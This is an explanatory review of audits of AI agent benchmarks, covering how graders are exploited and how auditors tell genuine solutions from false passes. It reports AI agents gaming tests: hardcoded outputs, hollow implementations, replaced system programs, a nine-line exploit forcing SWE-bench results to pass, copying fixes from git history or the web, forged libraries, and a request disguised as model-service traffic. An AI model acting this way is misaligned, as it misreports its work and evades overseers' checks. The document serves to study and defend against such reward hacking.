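The ten benchmarks cover software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and terminal work, among other fields. BenchJack produced a working exploit for each one and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving a task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task and grader, the exploit passed fewer than 90% of tasks. The exploit for SWE-bench Verified needed only nine lines of code, placed in a file that the testing program loads automatically. The code changed every reported result to a pass.

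BenchJack also recorded 219 flaws, most of which affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark. This total is weaker evidence than the exploits, which ran through the benchmarks' own scoring. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some flaws are harmless in isolation. Internet access, for example, may not help an agent if there is nothing useful to download. One hole in a shared grader is also enough to pass every task, so the near-perfect scores don't mean that nearly every task has poor tests.

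### Attacking tasks one by one

To find loopholes in individual tasks, an auditor has to attack each one separately. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all working blind, to attack 1,860 terminal tasks from five public collections. The largest collection, SETA, consists of automatically generated tasks, and the other four belong to the Terminal-Bench family.

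In more than 40,000 attempts, the attackers found apparent hacks in 395 tasks. Bercovich and colleagues then attacked these tasks again more thoroughly and confirmed 331 as hackable, using an LLM judge and manual spot checks. The published dataset, Terminal Wrench, contains 6,289 attempts from this second stage. The judge classified 3,632 as hacks and 1,216 as genuine solutions, and the other 1,441 did not pass. Models differed in how far they followed the instruction to cheat. Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 42% of its attempts, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

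Most of the hacks were simple. About 62% were hollow implementations, which pass the tests but contain no real logic, and 29% fabricated the expected output. In 12% of the hacks, the attacker replaced or altered a system program or standard library. One hack can belong to several categories. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hollow implementation from a disk-monitoring task. The agent's script ignored the diagnostic data and based its verdict on file names such as `failing_hdd`.

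A single task can have several unrelated loopholes, so an auditor who stops after the first successful attack can miss the others. One SETA task asks for a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Zhong and colleagues report that some agents installed empty packages with the right names, others started a dummy process, and others replaced the program that reports the resolutions with one that prints the expected answer.

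### Three counts from one set of attacks

Three papers with overlapping authors give different totals for the number of hackable terminal tasks.

| Source | Tasks examined | Hackable tasks | In SETA | In the Terminal-Bench family | In Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April 2026 | 1,860 | 331 | 241 | 90 | 14 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | 1,968 | 323 | 238 | 85 | 13 |
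| Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,860 | 409 | 238 | 171 | 47 |

All three papers used the same attacker models and report the same 3,632 hacks, so they should not be counted as three independent audits. The figure of 1,968 tasks includes 108 duplicates, because some tasks appear in more than one collection, which leaves 1,860 distinct tasks. Zhong and colleagues' 323 tasks are therefore about 17% of the distinct tasks, not the 16% they report.

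The count of 409 is hard to reconcile with the other two. It includes 86 more tasks than the June count, all from the Terminal-Bench family, but the number of hacks is the same. Duplicates cannot explain the difference, since including them would raise the April count only from 331 to 348. The April count, about 18% of the tasks examined, has the clearest basis because the paper documents each stage of selection and the dataset contains the tasks.

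Bercovich and colleagues recorded exploits specific to each task, so none of these counts includes the kind of loophole that BenchJack exploited in Terminal-Bench, where a flaw in the shared set-up let it pass almost all 89 tasks. Their figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0 also don't carry over to later versions. The benchmark's maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1 after a community review, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* notes.

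### The rate depends on the attacker

The share of tasks that an auditor finds hackable also depends on the attacker. Rajan (2026) showed this in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* by testing different attackers on the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and was warned not to submit that solution as its patch. It could propose up to three patches per task, and Rajan ran those that the attacker gave a confidence rating of at least 7 out of 10.

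Rajan counted a task as hackable if a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one other input. Such a difference doesn't always make the patch wrong, because the issue may allow both behaviours. The last column of the table therefore includes only differences on inputs that the issue describes.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable under the stricter standard |
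|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference solution withheld | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The newer model found more than twice as many hackable tasks, although the tests had not changed. In the Sonnet 4 run, one exploit for a Django task set a database connection's security options only when the file name exactly matched the one used in the test.

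The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. When it could see the reference solution, it hacked 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks. The tasks it hacked varied between runs, and it hacked 35 (71%) at least once. An auditor who repeats the attack and counts every task hacked in any run will therefore report a higher figure than one who runs it once, so readers can compare the figures only if both auditors state how many runs they counted.

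Withholding the reference solution lowered the rate from 57.8% to 32.0%, partly because the attacker then often submitted the real fix. The lower rate is more relevant to training, where a model wouldn't have the reference solution. It may still be too high, because the attacker could read tests that would normally be hidden. The sample is also small and not random, since Rajan took the first tasks in the dataset, which come from only two of its 12 projects. The study is a single-author preprint.

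Zeng and colleagues found a similar dependence in 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that a weaker model could solve. They gave each attacker three attempts per task. When the attackers could not read the verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37.3% of the tasks at least once, GPT-5.6 Sol hacked 68.6%, and Claude Opus 5 hacked 87.3%. When they could read it, the rates rose to 95.1%, 98.0% and 100%, respectively. The models therefore differed mostly in how well they could work out what the hidden tests would check.

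*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants known loopholes in tasks instead of relying on an attacker to discover them. But its instrumentation records only the planted loopholes, so it can't show how many others a task contains.

### One-shot attacks on newer benchmarks

Rajan also attacked four benchmarks released in 2026. Sonnet 5.5 generally made one blind attempt and one white-box attempt at each task. Rajan counted a pass as a hack only if the same work then failed an additional test or a corrected grader that the reference solution passed.

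| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks hacked |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 (23%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 (3.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |

The rate for SWE-Bench Pro V2 is notable because engineers had just spent 404 hours reviewing and repairing the benchmark. They discarded tasks whose tests they judged too weak rather than writing new tests, and they missed some weak tests. One task required a general program for rewriting search queries, but the attacker submitted a table of the 16 queries in the tests. In another, it wrote a security option that blocked only the two unsafe arguments used in the tests. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but Rajan's checks could not determine whether it was correct, so more than 23 tasks could be hackable.

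The three hacks on the two Terminal-Bench releases all came from white-box attempts. In two, the attacker could work out the hidden answer. One task drew its secret text from sentences the agent could read. The other generated its secret text from a fixed random seed, so the attacker could reproduce it. In the third hack, the attacker disabled part of the program that checks mathematical proofs.

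Low attack success rates after one or two attempts don't prove that a benchmark is secure, so Rajan tried a longer attack on Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. An agent running on Sonnet 5.5 had an hour per task to study how the grader probably worked, build an imitation of it and try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests or interfering with the grading. The agent finished its attempts on 61 tasks and passed none of them.

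### Corrupting the correct answer

Auditors can also test a grader without an attacker. In grader mutation, a program takes the reference solution's output, damages it in a known way and submits the result to the grader. If the damaged output still passes, the grader is too loose. The auditor knows in advance that the output is wrong, so they don't have to judge whether an attempt was a hack or a genuine solution.

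In the sorting task, the auditor would replace the correct list `[1, 2, 3]` with wrong ones such as `[3, 2, 1]` or `[1, 2]`, and the verifier would reject both. But it would still accept the function that drops repeated numbers, because changing the output doesn't add a test input with repeated numbers. Grader mutation checks how well a verifier rejects wrong outputs for the inputs it already tests, and can miss bugs that appear only on other inputs.

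Rajan applied the method to 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science. A program produced 780 damaged outputs, or mutants, by rescaling values, adding noise, shuffling rows, cutting files short, or inserting constants and invalid numbers. For 35 tasks, the verifier accepted no clearly wrong output beyond its stated precision, but the other five had loose verifiers.

One of the five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so a table could pass without giving a valid location for the best result, which the task also asked for. The other four accepted outputs with errors beyond their stated precision. One of them accepted a reconstructed map after the program had multiplied every value by 1.34. A specialist would have to decide whether that tolerance is a fault, because the scientific method behind the map is expected to underestimate the values somewhat.

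The one-shot attacks had hacked none of these five tasks, and the hour-long attack had failed on the four it finished. An attacker looks for a shortcut to a passing answer, so it may never submit a nearly correct answer with every value a third too high. A model could still produce such an answer by mistake and receive full credit.

### Separating the verifier from the agent

Many exploits, like the replaced Python program on SWE-Bench Pro, work because the verifier runs in the agent's own container. Even if the verifier restores its test files before it starts, the agent could have changed other programs and libraries there. Dan and colleagues saw this in ordinary runs of SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the agents weren't told to cheat. Some agents couldn't download a library they needed, so they altered the stored copies of libraries in the container or created a fake version. These changes did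 not appear in the submitted patch, so a reviewer reading it could not have noticed them.

While the agent works, the locked protocol for SWE-Bench Pro V2 lets the agent's container connect only to the service that runs the model. The protocol also switches off web tools outside the container and removes the fix from the project's history. When the agent finishes, the harness saves its changes as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the original container and runs the verifier there. Altered programs and libraries outside the patch don't carry over.

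The network limit is meant to stop models from looking up solutions online, a problem Dan and colleagues had measured. In an early round of their review, a leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Once GitHub was blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. In later runs with an open network, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites on 32 of 642 tasks and downloaded the task's own project on 25. The locked protocol prevented all such contacts and also blocked a request that Gemini had disguised as traffic to the model service.

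Gemini tampered with libraries or their records in three tasks, and Opus 5 and another model, Inkling, forged a library version. All these attempts passed in the agent's own container but failed in the clean one.

Zeng and colleagues measured how separation affects deliberate attacks. Their system copies only specified files from the agent's container to a separate one for grading. They tested it on the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, before making any other repairs. The table shows the share of tasks that Opus 5 hacked at least once in three attempts. The hints in the middle row describe eight published exploits, most of which replace a program the verifier uses.

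| Information given to the attacker | Shared container | Separate container |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the ordinary task | 87.3% | 47.1% |
| Published exploits | 100% | 27.5% |
| The verifier's code | 100% | 99.0% |

Grading in a separate, clean container blocked most of the published exploits, but an attacker that could read the tests still hacked nearly every task. Because a clean container doesn't make weak tests stricter, such an attacker can write code that passes them without actually doing the task.

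KernelBench's verifier has to run the agent's program to measure its speed, so a separate container alone couldn't stop the program from interfering with the measurement. Zeng and colleagues therefore also moved the timing into an outside process. Together, the two changes reduced the share of tasks that Opus 5 could hack blind from 98.1% to 7.5%.

Separation also depends on which files the system copies into the clean container. In one task based on the astronomy library Astropy, the system at first copied the agent's entire project folder, including test files that the agent could replace. BenchJack's nine-line exploit for SWE-bench Verified would also be copied, because it is part of the submitted patch, so Dan and colleagues also search each patch for signs of forgery, such as a large new folder that imitates a known library. A closed network also cannot stop a model from reproducing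 a fix that it memorised during training.

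## How do auditors tell a genuine solution from a false pass?

A pass shows only that the verifier accepted the work. Four agents could all pass the sorting task: one writes a correct sort, one writes a sort that drops repeated numbers, one writes a function that always returns `[1, 2, 3]`, and one finds the developer's own solution online and pastes it in. An auditor can expose the dropped numbers and the constant function by running the code on new inputs. The pasted solution is correct on every input, so the auditor has to look for the copying in the trajectory.

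### Comparing a patch with the reference solution

Attacker agents sometimes pass with a correct fix, so in the audit of SWE-bench Verified Rajan checked their passing patches in two stages.

In the first stage, a program strips spacing, comments and trivial variations from the attacker's patch and the reference patch, then compares the changed lines. If they match, the attacker has submitted the real fix.

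The second stage uses probes, short programs that run the reference solution and an attacker's patch on the same inputs. Claude Opus 5.5 read the issue, the reference patch and the attacker's patches, and wrote a probe that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran each probe twice on the reference solution, discarded any input that gave two different results, and then ran the probe on each of the attacker's patches. In the sorting task, the list `[2, 2, 1]` would be a useful input because the reference solution returns `[1, 2, 2]` and the function that drops repeats returns `[1, 2]`.

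Claude Sonnet 4 produced 25 passing patches on 14 tasks. Five matched the reference patch as text, and the probes found two more that behaved the same way as the reference. One of these two called `value.tobytes()` where the reference called `bytes(value)`, which gives the same result for the kind of data involved, so a text comparison would have missed the match. But probes can also miss differences, because two programs that agree on a dozen inputs may differ on another.

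On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had passed only with the real fix. Removing those tasks lowered the share of hackable tasks from 28.6% to 22.4%. Real fixes were miscounted as exploits more often when the attacker could not see any of the reference solution. Over three runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 supposed exploits were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 when the attacker had seen part of the fix and knew not to submit it. The model labelled one patch a "minimal true fix". If the real fix is only a few lines long, it may be the shortest way to pass the tests. The model may also have reproduced some fixes from its training data. In either case, an audit that counts every pass by an attacker will report too many hacks.

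### When a different patch is also correct

Like the in-place sort, a patch can behave differently from the reference solution and still be correct. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *TestJack*, citing the earlier study *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. That study's reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined as incorrect, and could not tell whether most of them were correct or incorrect.

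Rajan's stricter count partly separates incorrect patches from valid alternatives by including only inputs that the probe-writing model marked as described in the issue. If the issue states what should happen for an input, a patch that does something else is less likely to be a valid alternative.

However, the stricter count also excludes some obvious hacks. A person read Sonnet 4's passing patches and found real hacks on eight tasks, but only four of those tasks remain in the stricter count. One of the excluded tasks, from the astronomy library Astropy, concerns the documentation text attached to properties. The attacker's patch checks whether a property is called `bar` and, if so, sets its text to `BAR`, because those are the values in the test. In the probes, this patch behaved differently from the reference solution, but not on an input marked as coming from the issue.

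### Testing passing attempts against the instruction

TestJack is a tool for auditing the passes of ordinary agents, which nobody has told to cheat. It writes new tests for each passing attempt. If a model wrote these tests from the instruction alone, it might get the expected result wrong. If it wrote them from the reference solution alone, it might insist on details that the instruction leaves open. TestJack therefore uses the instruction to decide what to test and the reference solution to check the expected result. A new test counts against an attempt only if it meets three conditions:

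- The test checks something that the instruction requires.
- The reference solution passes the test.
- The attempt fails the test.

An audit agent running on GPT-5.5 starts with three copies of the project: one with the attempt, one with the reference solution and one unchanged. It splits the instruction into separate requirements and notes which ones the original tests cover. It also searches the attempt for code that the tests never run, hardcoded expected values and special treatment of the tested inputs. When it suspects a fault, it writes a test and runs it on the attempt and the reference solution. A second agent then reviews the test against the instruction alone and rejects it if it requires anything the instruction doesn't. One accepted test is enough to refute an attempt.

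Two false passes come from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original programming tasks. One task was to assign values to parts of a list. An agent's patch wrote into the list while still reading from it, so `a[::-1] = a`, which should reverse the list, gave the wrong result. The original tests missed this because they only copied values from a separate list. In the other task, the tests checked that a compressed snapshot was smaller than an earlier one, but never tried to decompress it. The agent cut off the end of the data, which left the file unusable.

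Requirements that the instruction only implies are harder to judge, so TestJack checks how other models handled them. If more than half of the models with passing attempts usually left out the implied behaviour, TestJack attributes the omission to the instruction and does not refute any attempt for it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can excuse real omissions. Models may understand a requirement and still skip it, because they receive no credit for behaviour that the tests don't check.

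TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts, or 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

Most of the attempts and 80% of the refutations came from DeepSWE, so it largely determines the overall figure. TestJack refuted 18.6% of passes on the other four benchmarks combined.

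Yao and colleagues also report that the overall pass rate falls from 50.6% to 33.2% after the audit. The lower rate corrects for false passes but not for false rejections, because TestJack examines only passing attempts and assumes that the original tests are fair. TestJack also can't detect an error that an attempt shares with the reference solution. In the flipt task whose reference solution treats "is not one of" as "is one of", a correct new test would fail on that solution, so TestJack would discard the test.

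A cheaper version of TestJack examines a few attempts at each task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the full audit's refutations at 15.4% of the cost. But only about half of the cheaper version's refutations matched the full audit's. Yao and colleagues attribute the mismatches mainly to underspecified instructions. SWE-ABS, an older method, writes its extra tests without using any attempts, and it found only 9.9% of the full audit's refutations. Many mistakes depend on how a particular agent approached the task, so they are hard to anticipate.

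### Two very different counts on DeepSWE

DeepSWE's developers wrote its tests by hand and intended them to accept any correct implementation. TestJack refuted 43.5% of the passes it examined on version 1.0, while Rajan confirmed only 0.9% of passes as wrong on version 1.1. The two audits covered different models and attempts, and they also used very different standards for confirming a false pass.

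Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the five highest-scoring models whose patches were available, and narrowed them down in three steps.

| Step | Patches left | Share of all 1,344 |
|---|---|---|
| The patch and the reference solution differ on a stated requirement | 542 | 40.3% |
| Two models, working separately, both judge the patch wrong | 47 | 3.5% |
| A stricter model review confirms the error | 12 | 0.9% |

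The share after the first step is close to TestJack's result. TestJack also has a model review each test, but it needs only one accepted test to reach a verdict. Rajan required three separate verdicts that the patch itself was wrong. The last review judged 20 of the 47 remaining patches harmless and was unsure about 15. The two shares, 40.3% and 43.5%, may be close partly by coincidence, because the audits ran different tests on different patches, but the similarity suggests that the confirmation rules account for much of the gap.

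Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound. For the eight tasks with confirmed errors, Rajan ran the new tests on every passing patch from the leaderboard, and the tests rejected 19 more patches, which no one has reviewed. No human labeled the patches in Rajan's DeepSWE audit, and TestJack uses models both to write and to review its tests. The higher figure is best read as the share of passes that one model judged to break a requirement, and the lower one as the share with an error that repeated attempts failed to rule out.

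### Judging how the agent passed

A failed extra test shows that the work is wrong, but not whether the agent made a mistake or exploited the verifier. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, tried to separate the two by reading trajectories. They work at Scale AI, which also produces some of the benchmarks they examined. They call a pass "unearned" if the solution does not show the ability the task is meant to measure. An unearned pass counts as a violation, their term for confirmed reward hacking, only if the trajectory contains evidence of three things:

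- The agent used a specific method to get around the evaluation or misrepresent its work.
- It did so knowingly.
- The method affected the grade, or the agent intended it to.

Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing trajectories from five groups of tasks. A program first searched each trajectory for signs of a false pass, such as access to the project's git history, outside websites or the grader's files. An LLM judge then read the trajectory and gave a verdict, and a second judge tried to overturn it. If the two disagreed, another model decided.

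Two examples come from SWE Atlas tasks that ask an agent to write tests. In one, the agent downloaded the project's own version of the test file and copied its structure and expected values, which Luo and colleagues counted as a violation. In the other, the agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the grading criteria required an existing one. This pass was unearned because the verifier failed to enforce that criterion, but nothing suggested that the agent had tried to exploit the grader.

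To check the process, two of the paper's authors independently labelled 39 trajectories as legitimate, unearned or a violation. They agreed on 31, and the models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it leaves out the eight trajectories on which the two disagreed.

### Copied solutions

Models can easily copy solutions to benchmarks built from old bugs because the fixes are often public. An implausible score is sometimes the first sign of this. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI developer Poolside, describes a training run whose SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, so Poolside suspected reward hacking and traced the main loophole to the task's container image.

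Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit for Cursor, a coding tool company, that measured copying directly. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) dates the audit to June 2026. An auditing agent read 731 SWE-Bench Pro trajectories by Claude Opus 4.8 without seeing whether each attempt had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. The model found the fix on the public web in 57% of all trajectories and in the project's git history in 9%.

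Agents sometimes discover by accident that a fix exists. In a task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq, an agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container. The bug did not appear, because the installed copy was newer than the fix. The agent realised that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the answer.

Cursor then removed the git history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Opus could evidently solve many of the tasks whose fixes it had copied, because the score would have fallen to about 32% if it could solve none of them. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 review found a similar pattern, with about two-thirds of the tasks passed by copying still passing when GitHub was blocked.

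A copied pass is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can solve the task. Rerunning the task without access to the answer gives better evidence, although some results will change by chance. Dan and colleagues cite a separate revision, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, in which blocking access to answers turned 186 of one model's passes into failures. Only 15 failures became passes, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the new failures.

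Cursor has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells Composer 2.5, a coding model that competes with Opus, and promotes its own private benchmark. Yet Composer's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, a larger drop than Opus's. Jain reports no human check of the auditing agent's labels, so the drop in scores is stronger evidence than the 63% figure. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt, because agents attempted more hacks when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

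Luo and colleagues found that copying varied greatly between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Fable 5 had violations on 36 of the 49 tasks they compared, while its successor, Fable 5.1, had them on only 4 of 36. For OpenAI's models, the count fell from 71 of 104 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol to none of 96 with GPT-6 Astra. Much of the decline came from less use of git history. The newer models may be less inclined to look for answers, but the test set-ups also differed in how much access they gave, which may explain part of the decline.

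Luo and colleagues also followed three tasks through repair to see whether agents could still pass after losing access to the answer.

In the first example, from the automation program Ansible, Claude Opus 4.7 had copied the real fix from the git history. Luo and colleagues removed the fix from the history, and new attempts still passed.

The second task asks an agent to reconstruct a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models had passed by downloading an existing description, each from a different website, so blocking one site would not have been enough. Each model then made three new attempts without network access, and only one of the nine passed. In that attempt, Fable 5 worked out the robot's joint positions from the supplied 3D shapes. The task was possible without a download, but the earlier passes had made it look much easier than it was.

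In the third case, a repair left another copy of the answer accessible. Luo and colleagues had removed a route to the answer through the git history of a SWE-Bench Pro task, and the original command no longer worked. But the container still held a readable copy of a hidden test, and one of seven new attempts found it. After they deleted that copy, another round produced one legitimate pass, and no attempt reached the protected material.

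### Tasks with built-in evidence of cheating

Researchers can avoid much of this investigation by designing tasks in which cheating is easy to recognise, for example by making an honest pass impossible. According to Luo and colleagues, the benchmark ImpossibleBench changes tasks so that no solution can satisfy both the instruction and the tests. A similar version of the sorting task would have an instruction to sort in ascending order and a test that required `[3, 2, 1]`. An agent that followed the instruction would fail, so any agent that passed must have violated it.

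*Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants loopholes in winnable games. The agent can explore a simulated set of files, one of which may contain the answer or reveal a bug in the game. For each loophole, the designer writes a rule that takes the agent's current situation and next action and returns 1 if the action uses the loophole, or 0 if it doesn't. The environment can then record every use automatically, without an LLM judge.

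Across 12 models, the average share of trajectories with at least one hack ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. A model's behaviour with one loophole did not reliably predict its behaviour with another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer file, but it exploited a planted bug in 28% of trajectories. Agents that kept their memory from one game to the next were much more likely to hack again after doing so once.

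The automatic rule is precise, but it can be stricter than a human judgment. Opening the answer file counts as a hack even if the agent ignores what it finds, whereas Luo and colleagues would ask for evidence that the agent knowingly used the file to affect its grade. These environments measure how models respond to loopholes that researchers planted, so auditors can't use them to determine which passes on an existing benchmark were genuine.

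### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

A patch can solve the issue, pass a fair set of tests and still not be good enough to use. In March 2026, METR published a study of this problem on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

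The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a perfect score, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

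Some of the rejected patches were false passes because they did not fix the issue or they broke other code, and better tests could catch those. Others worked but were untidy, needlessly long or inconsistent with the project's standards, which behavioural tests cannot measure. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. METR also notes that each model had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after the first review.

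## How do auditors tell a hard task from a broken one?

A task that every model fails may be too hard for current models or impossible to pass. If the developer of the sorting task typed `[1, 3, 2]` as the expected result, every correct sort would fail, and the pass rate would be 0%, the same as for an unsolved research problem. A task with a very high pass rate may be easy, or its verifier may have a loophole. Auditors therefore also examine how the attempts failed and whether anyone can solve the task from its instruction.

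### Pass rates of rejected tasks

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, including 555 proposed tasks that were never added to the benchmark. An LLM judge read the review discussion of each proposal and picked one main reason for the rejection.

| Main reason for rejection | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|
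| Too easy | 64% |
| Poor quality or metadata | 45% |
| Hackable verifier | 41% |
| Broken or unstable setting | 18% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instruction | 17% |
| Verifier tied to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |

Auditors can use pass rates to identify easy tasks fairly well, but not to tell a broken setting, an unclear instruction and a hard task apart, because all three could have the same rate. Tasks with hackable verifiers have middling pass rates, so an auditor who examined only the extremes would miss many of them.

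### Tasks that no agent passed

Of the 639 Terminal-Bench 3 tasks that agents attempted, 125 were never passed by an ordinary agent. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues ran a series of checks on each of these tasks in a fixed order and labeled the task according to the first check that applied.

| Check | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Infrastructure problems caused at least half of the failures | Limited by infrastructure | 8 |
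| Saved files prove that an agent can get past the verifier without solving the task | Passable only by an exploit | 4 |
| The reference solution passed every time anyone ran it | Candidate for a hard task | 78 |
| None of the above | Unresolved | 21 |

Two of these tasks show why the records matter. Both have a pass rate of 0%, but only the failures on `iron-codex` could reveal a limit of the models. Agents failed that task 33 times, although the reference solution passes, and half of the failed attempts produced more than 275,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). On the other task, `pipeline-tied-weights`, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

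The 78 candidates may still include unfair tasks. The pylint task that requires a function called `get_annotation` would pass all of these checks if no agent chose that name. The records also contain only one run of the reference solution for each of 53 candidates.

Time limits can also make a possible task look impossible. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security policies, counts a failed attempt as a timeout if the agent used at least 95% of its allowed time. It also reruns each reference solution under the strictest policy. If the solution no longer works, the auditors try to write one that complies. Some tasks require an action the policy forbids, so no agent could complete them.

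### Solving the task from the instruction

An auditor gets stronger evidence that a task is solvable when someone other than its author solves it from the instruction alone, because a reference solution can depend on knowledge that the instruction doesn't provide. Bercovich gives the example of an encryption task whose reference solution already contains the key. That solution passes, but it doesn't show that an agent could find the key.

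*ProgAgent* (2026), a method for training agents to use software tools, uses a separate agent to tell hard tasks from broken ones. This agent writes and runs its own solver for each task, then checks whether the tools, the setting and the verifier are consistent with the instruction. The builders repair any faults before they measure the task's difficulty.

If nobody can solve a task, the auditor can add hints. Bercovich suggests naming the intended method in the instruction and running the agent again. If the agent now passes, the hard part was choosing the method. If it still fails, the auditor should look more closely at the verifier. When adding one disputed fact makes a task very easy, the task was probably testing whether the agent could guess that fact.

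Dan and colleagues report on 27 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Every earlier combination of model and agent software had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Most of the apparent difficulty came from the old instructions. Newer models or extra attempts may explain some of the change, but they are unlikely to explain why so many tasks went from being solved by no system to being solved by every frontier system.

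Those 18 tasks also show that agreement between models is weak evidence of difficulty. Models from different developers can all fail because the task is hard, or because they all follow the same misleading instruction. The way they fail helps auditors tell which. Bercovich is suspicious when several agents reach the same wrong answer, as they would if they all copied the single space from OpenLibrary's faulty example. He also checks whether the agents fail at the step the task's author expected to be difficult. If they all fail somewhere else, the author has misjudged what makes the task hard.

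### The Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues built the Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2 from tasks that at least two of five model families had failed across several runs. Expert reviewers removed three of the 54 candidates. On each of the remaining 51 tasks, the reference solution passes, an empty patch fails, and at least one agent has succeeded.

The Hard split separates some systems that score similarly on the full benchmark.

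| Model | All 642 tasks | Hard split (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash do about equally well on the 591 tasks outside the Hard split, but Astra solves 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini only 30. One Hard task changes a score by about two percentage points, so the split does not reliably separate the top four models in the table.

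The agent program a model runs in also affects how hard these tasks are. Inkling solved 21, 29 and 32 of them in three different programs. The engineers also edited 39 of the 51 instructions after choosing the split, so unclear wording may have caused some of the failures that got tasks into it.

Each of the benchmark's 642 tasks has at least one pass, which Dan and colleagues take as independent confirmation that all are solvable. But Rajan's attacker hacked 23 of 100 tasks from this benchmark, so a pass is better evidence that a task is solvable when someone has also checked the work.

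### Human times and other measures of effort

If a person can complete a task, the task is possible, and the time they take measures its difficulty without relying on any model. If a task takes a person ten minutes and strong models always fail it, an auditor has good reason to look for a fault.

Few long tasks have measured human times. In the task suite that METR (2026) released in January, 31 of the 228 tasks should take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Researchers estimated the other 26. An estimate doesn't prove that anyone can finish the task, and METR (2026) explained in March that researchers also estimate times for tasks that people have tried without success.

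The times are also imprecise. METR calculates that 80% of individual measured times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

Errors of that size can easily lead an auditor to mistake a hard task for a broken one. METR models an agent's chance of success as a curve that falls as tasks get longer. In a simple version, an agent that passes half of all four-hour tasks has a success rate of 4/(4 + *t*) on a task of *t* hours. If a task is estimated to take four hours and the estimate is right, the chance of eight failures in a row is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, so eight failures would suggest a fault. But if the task really takes 16 hours, the agent's success rate is 20%, and the chance of eight failures is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

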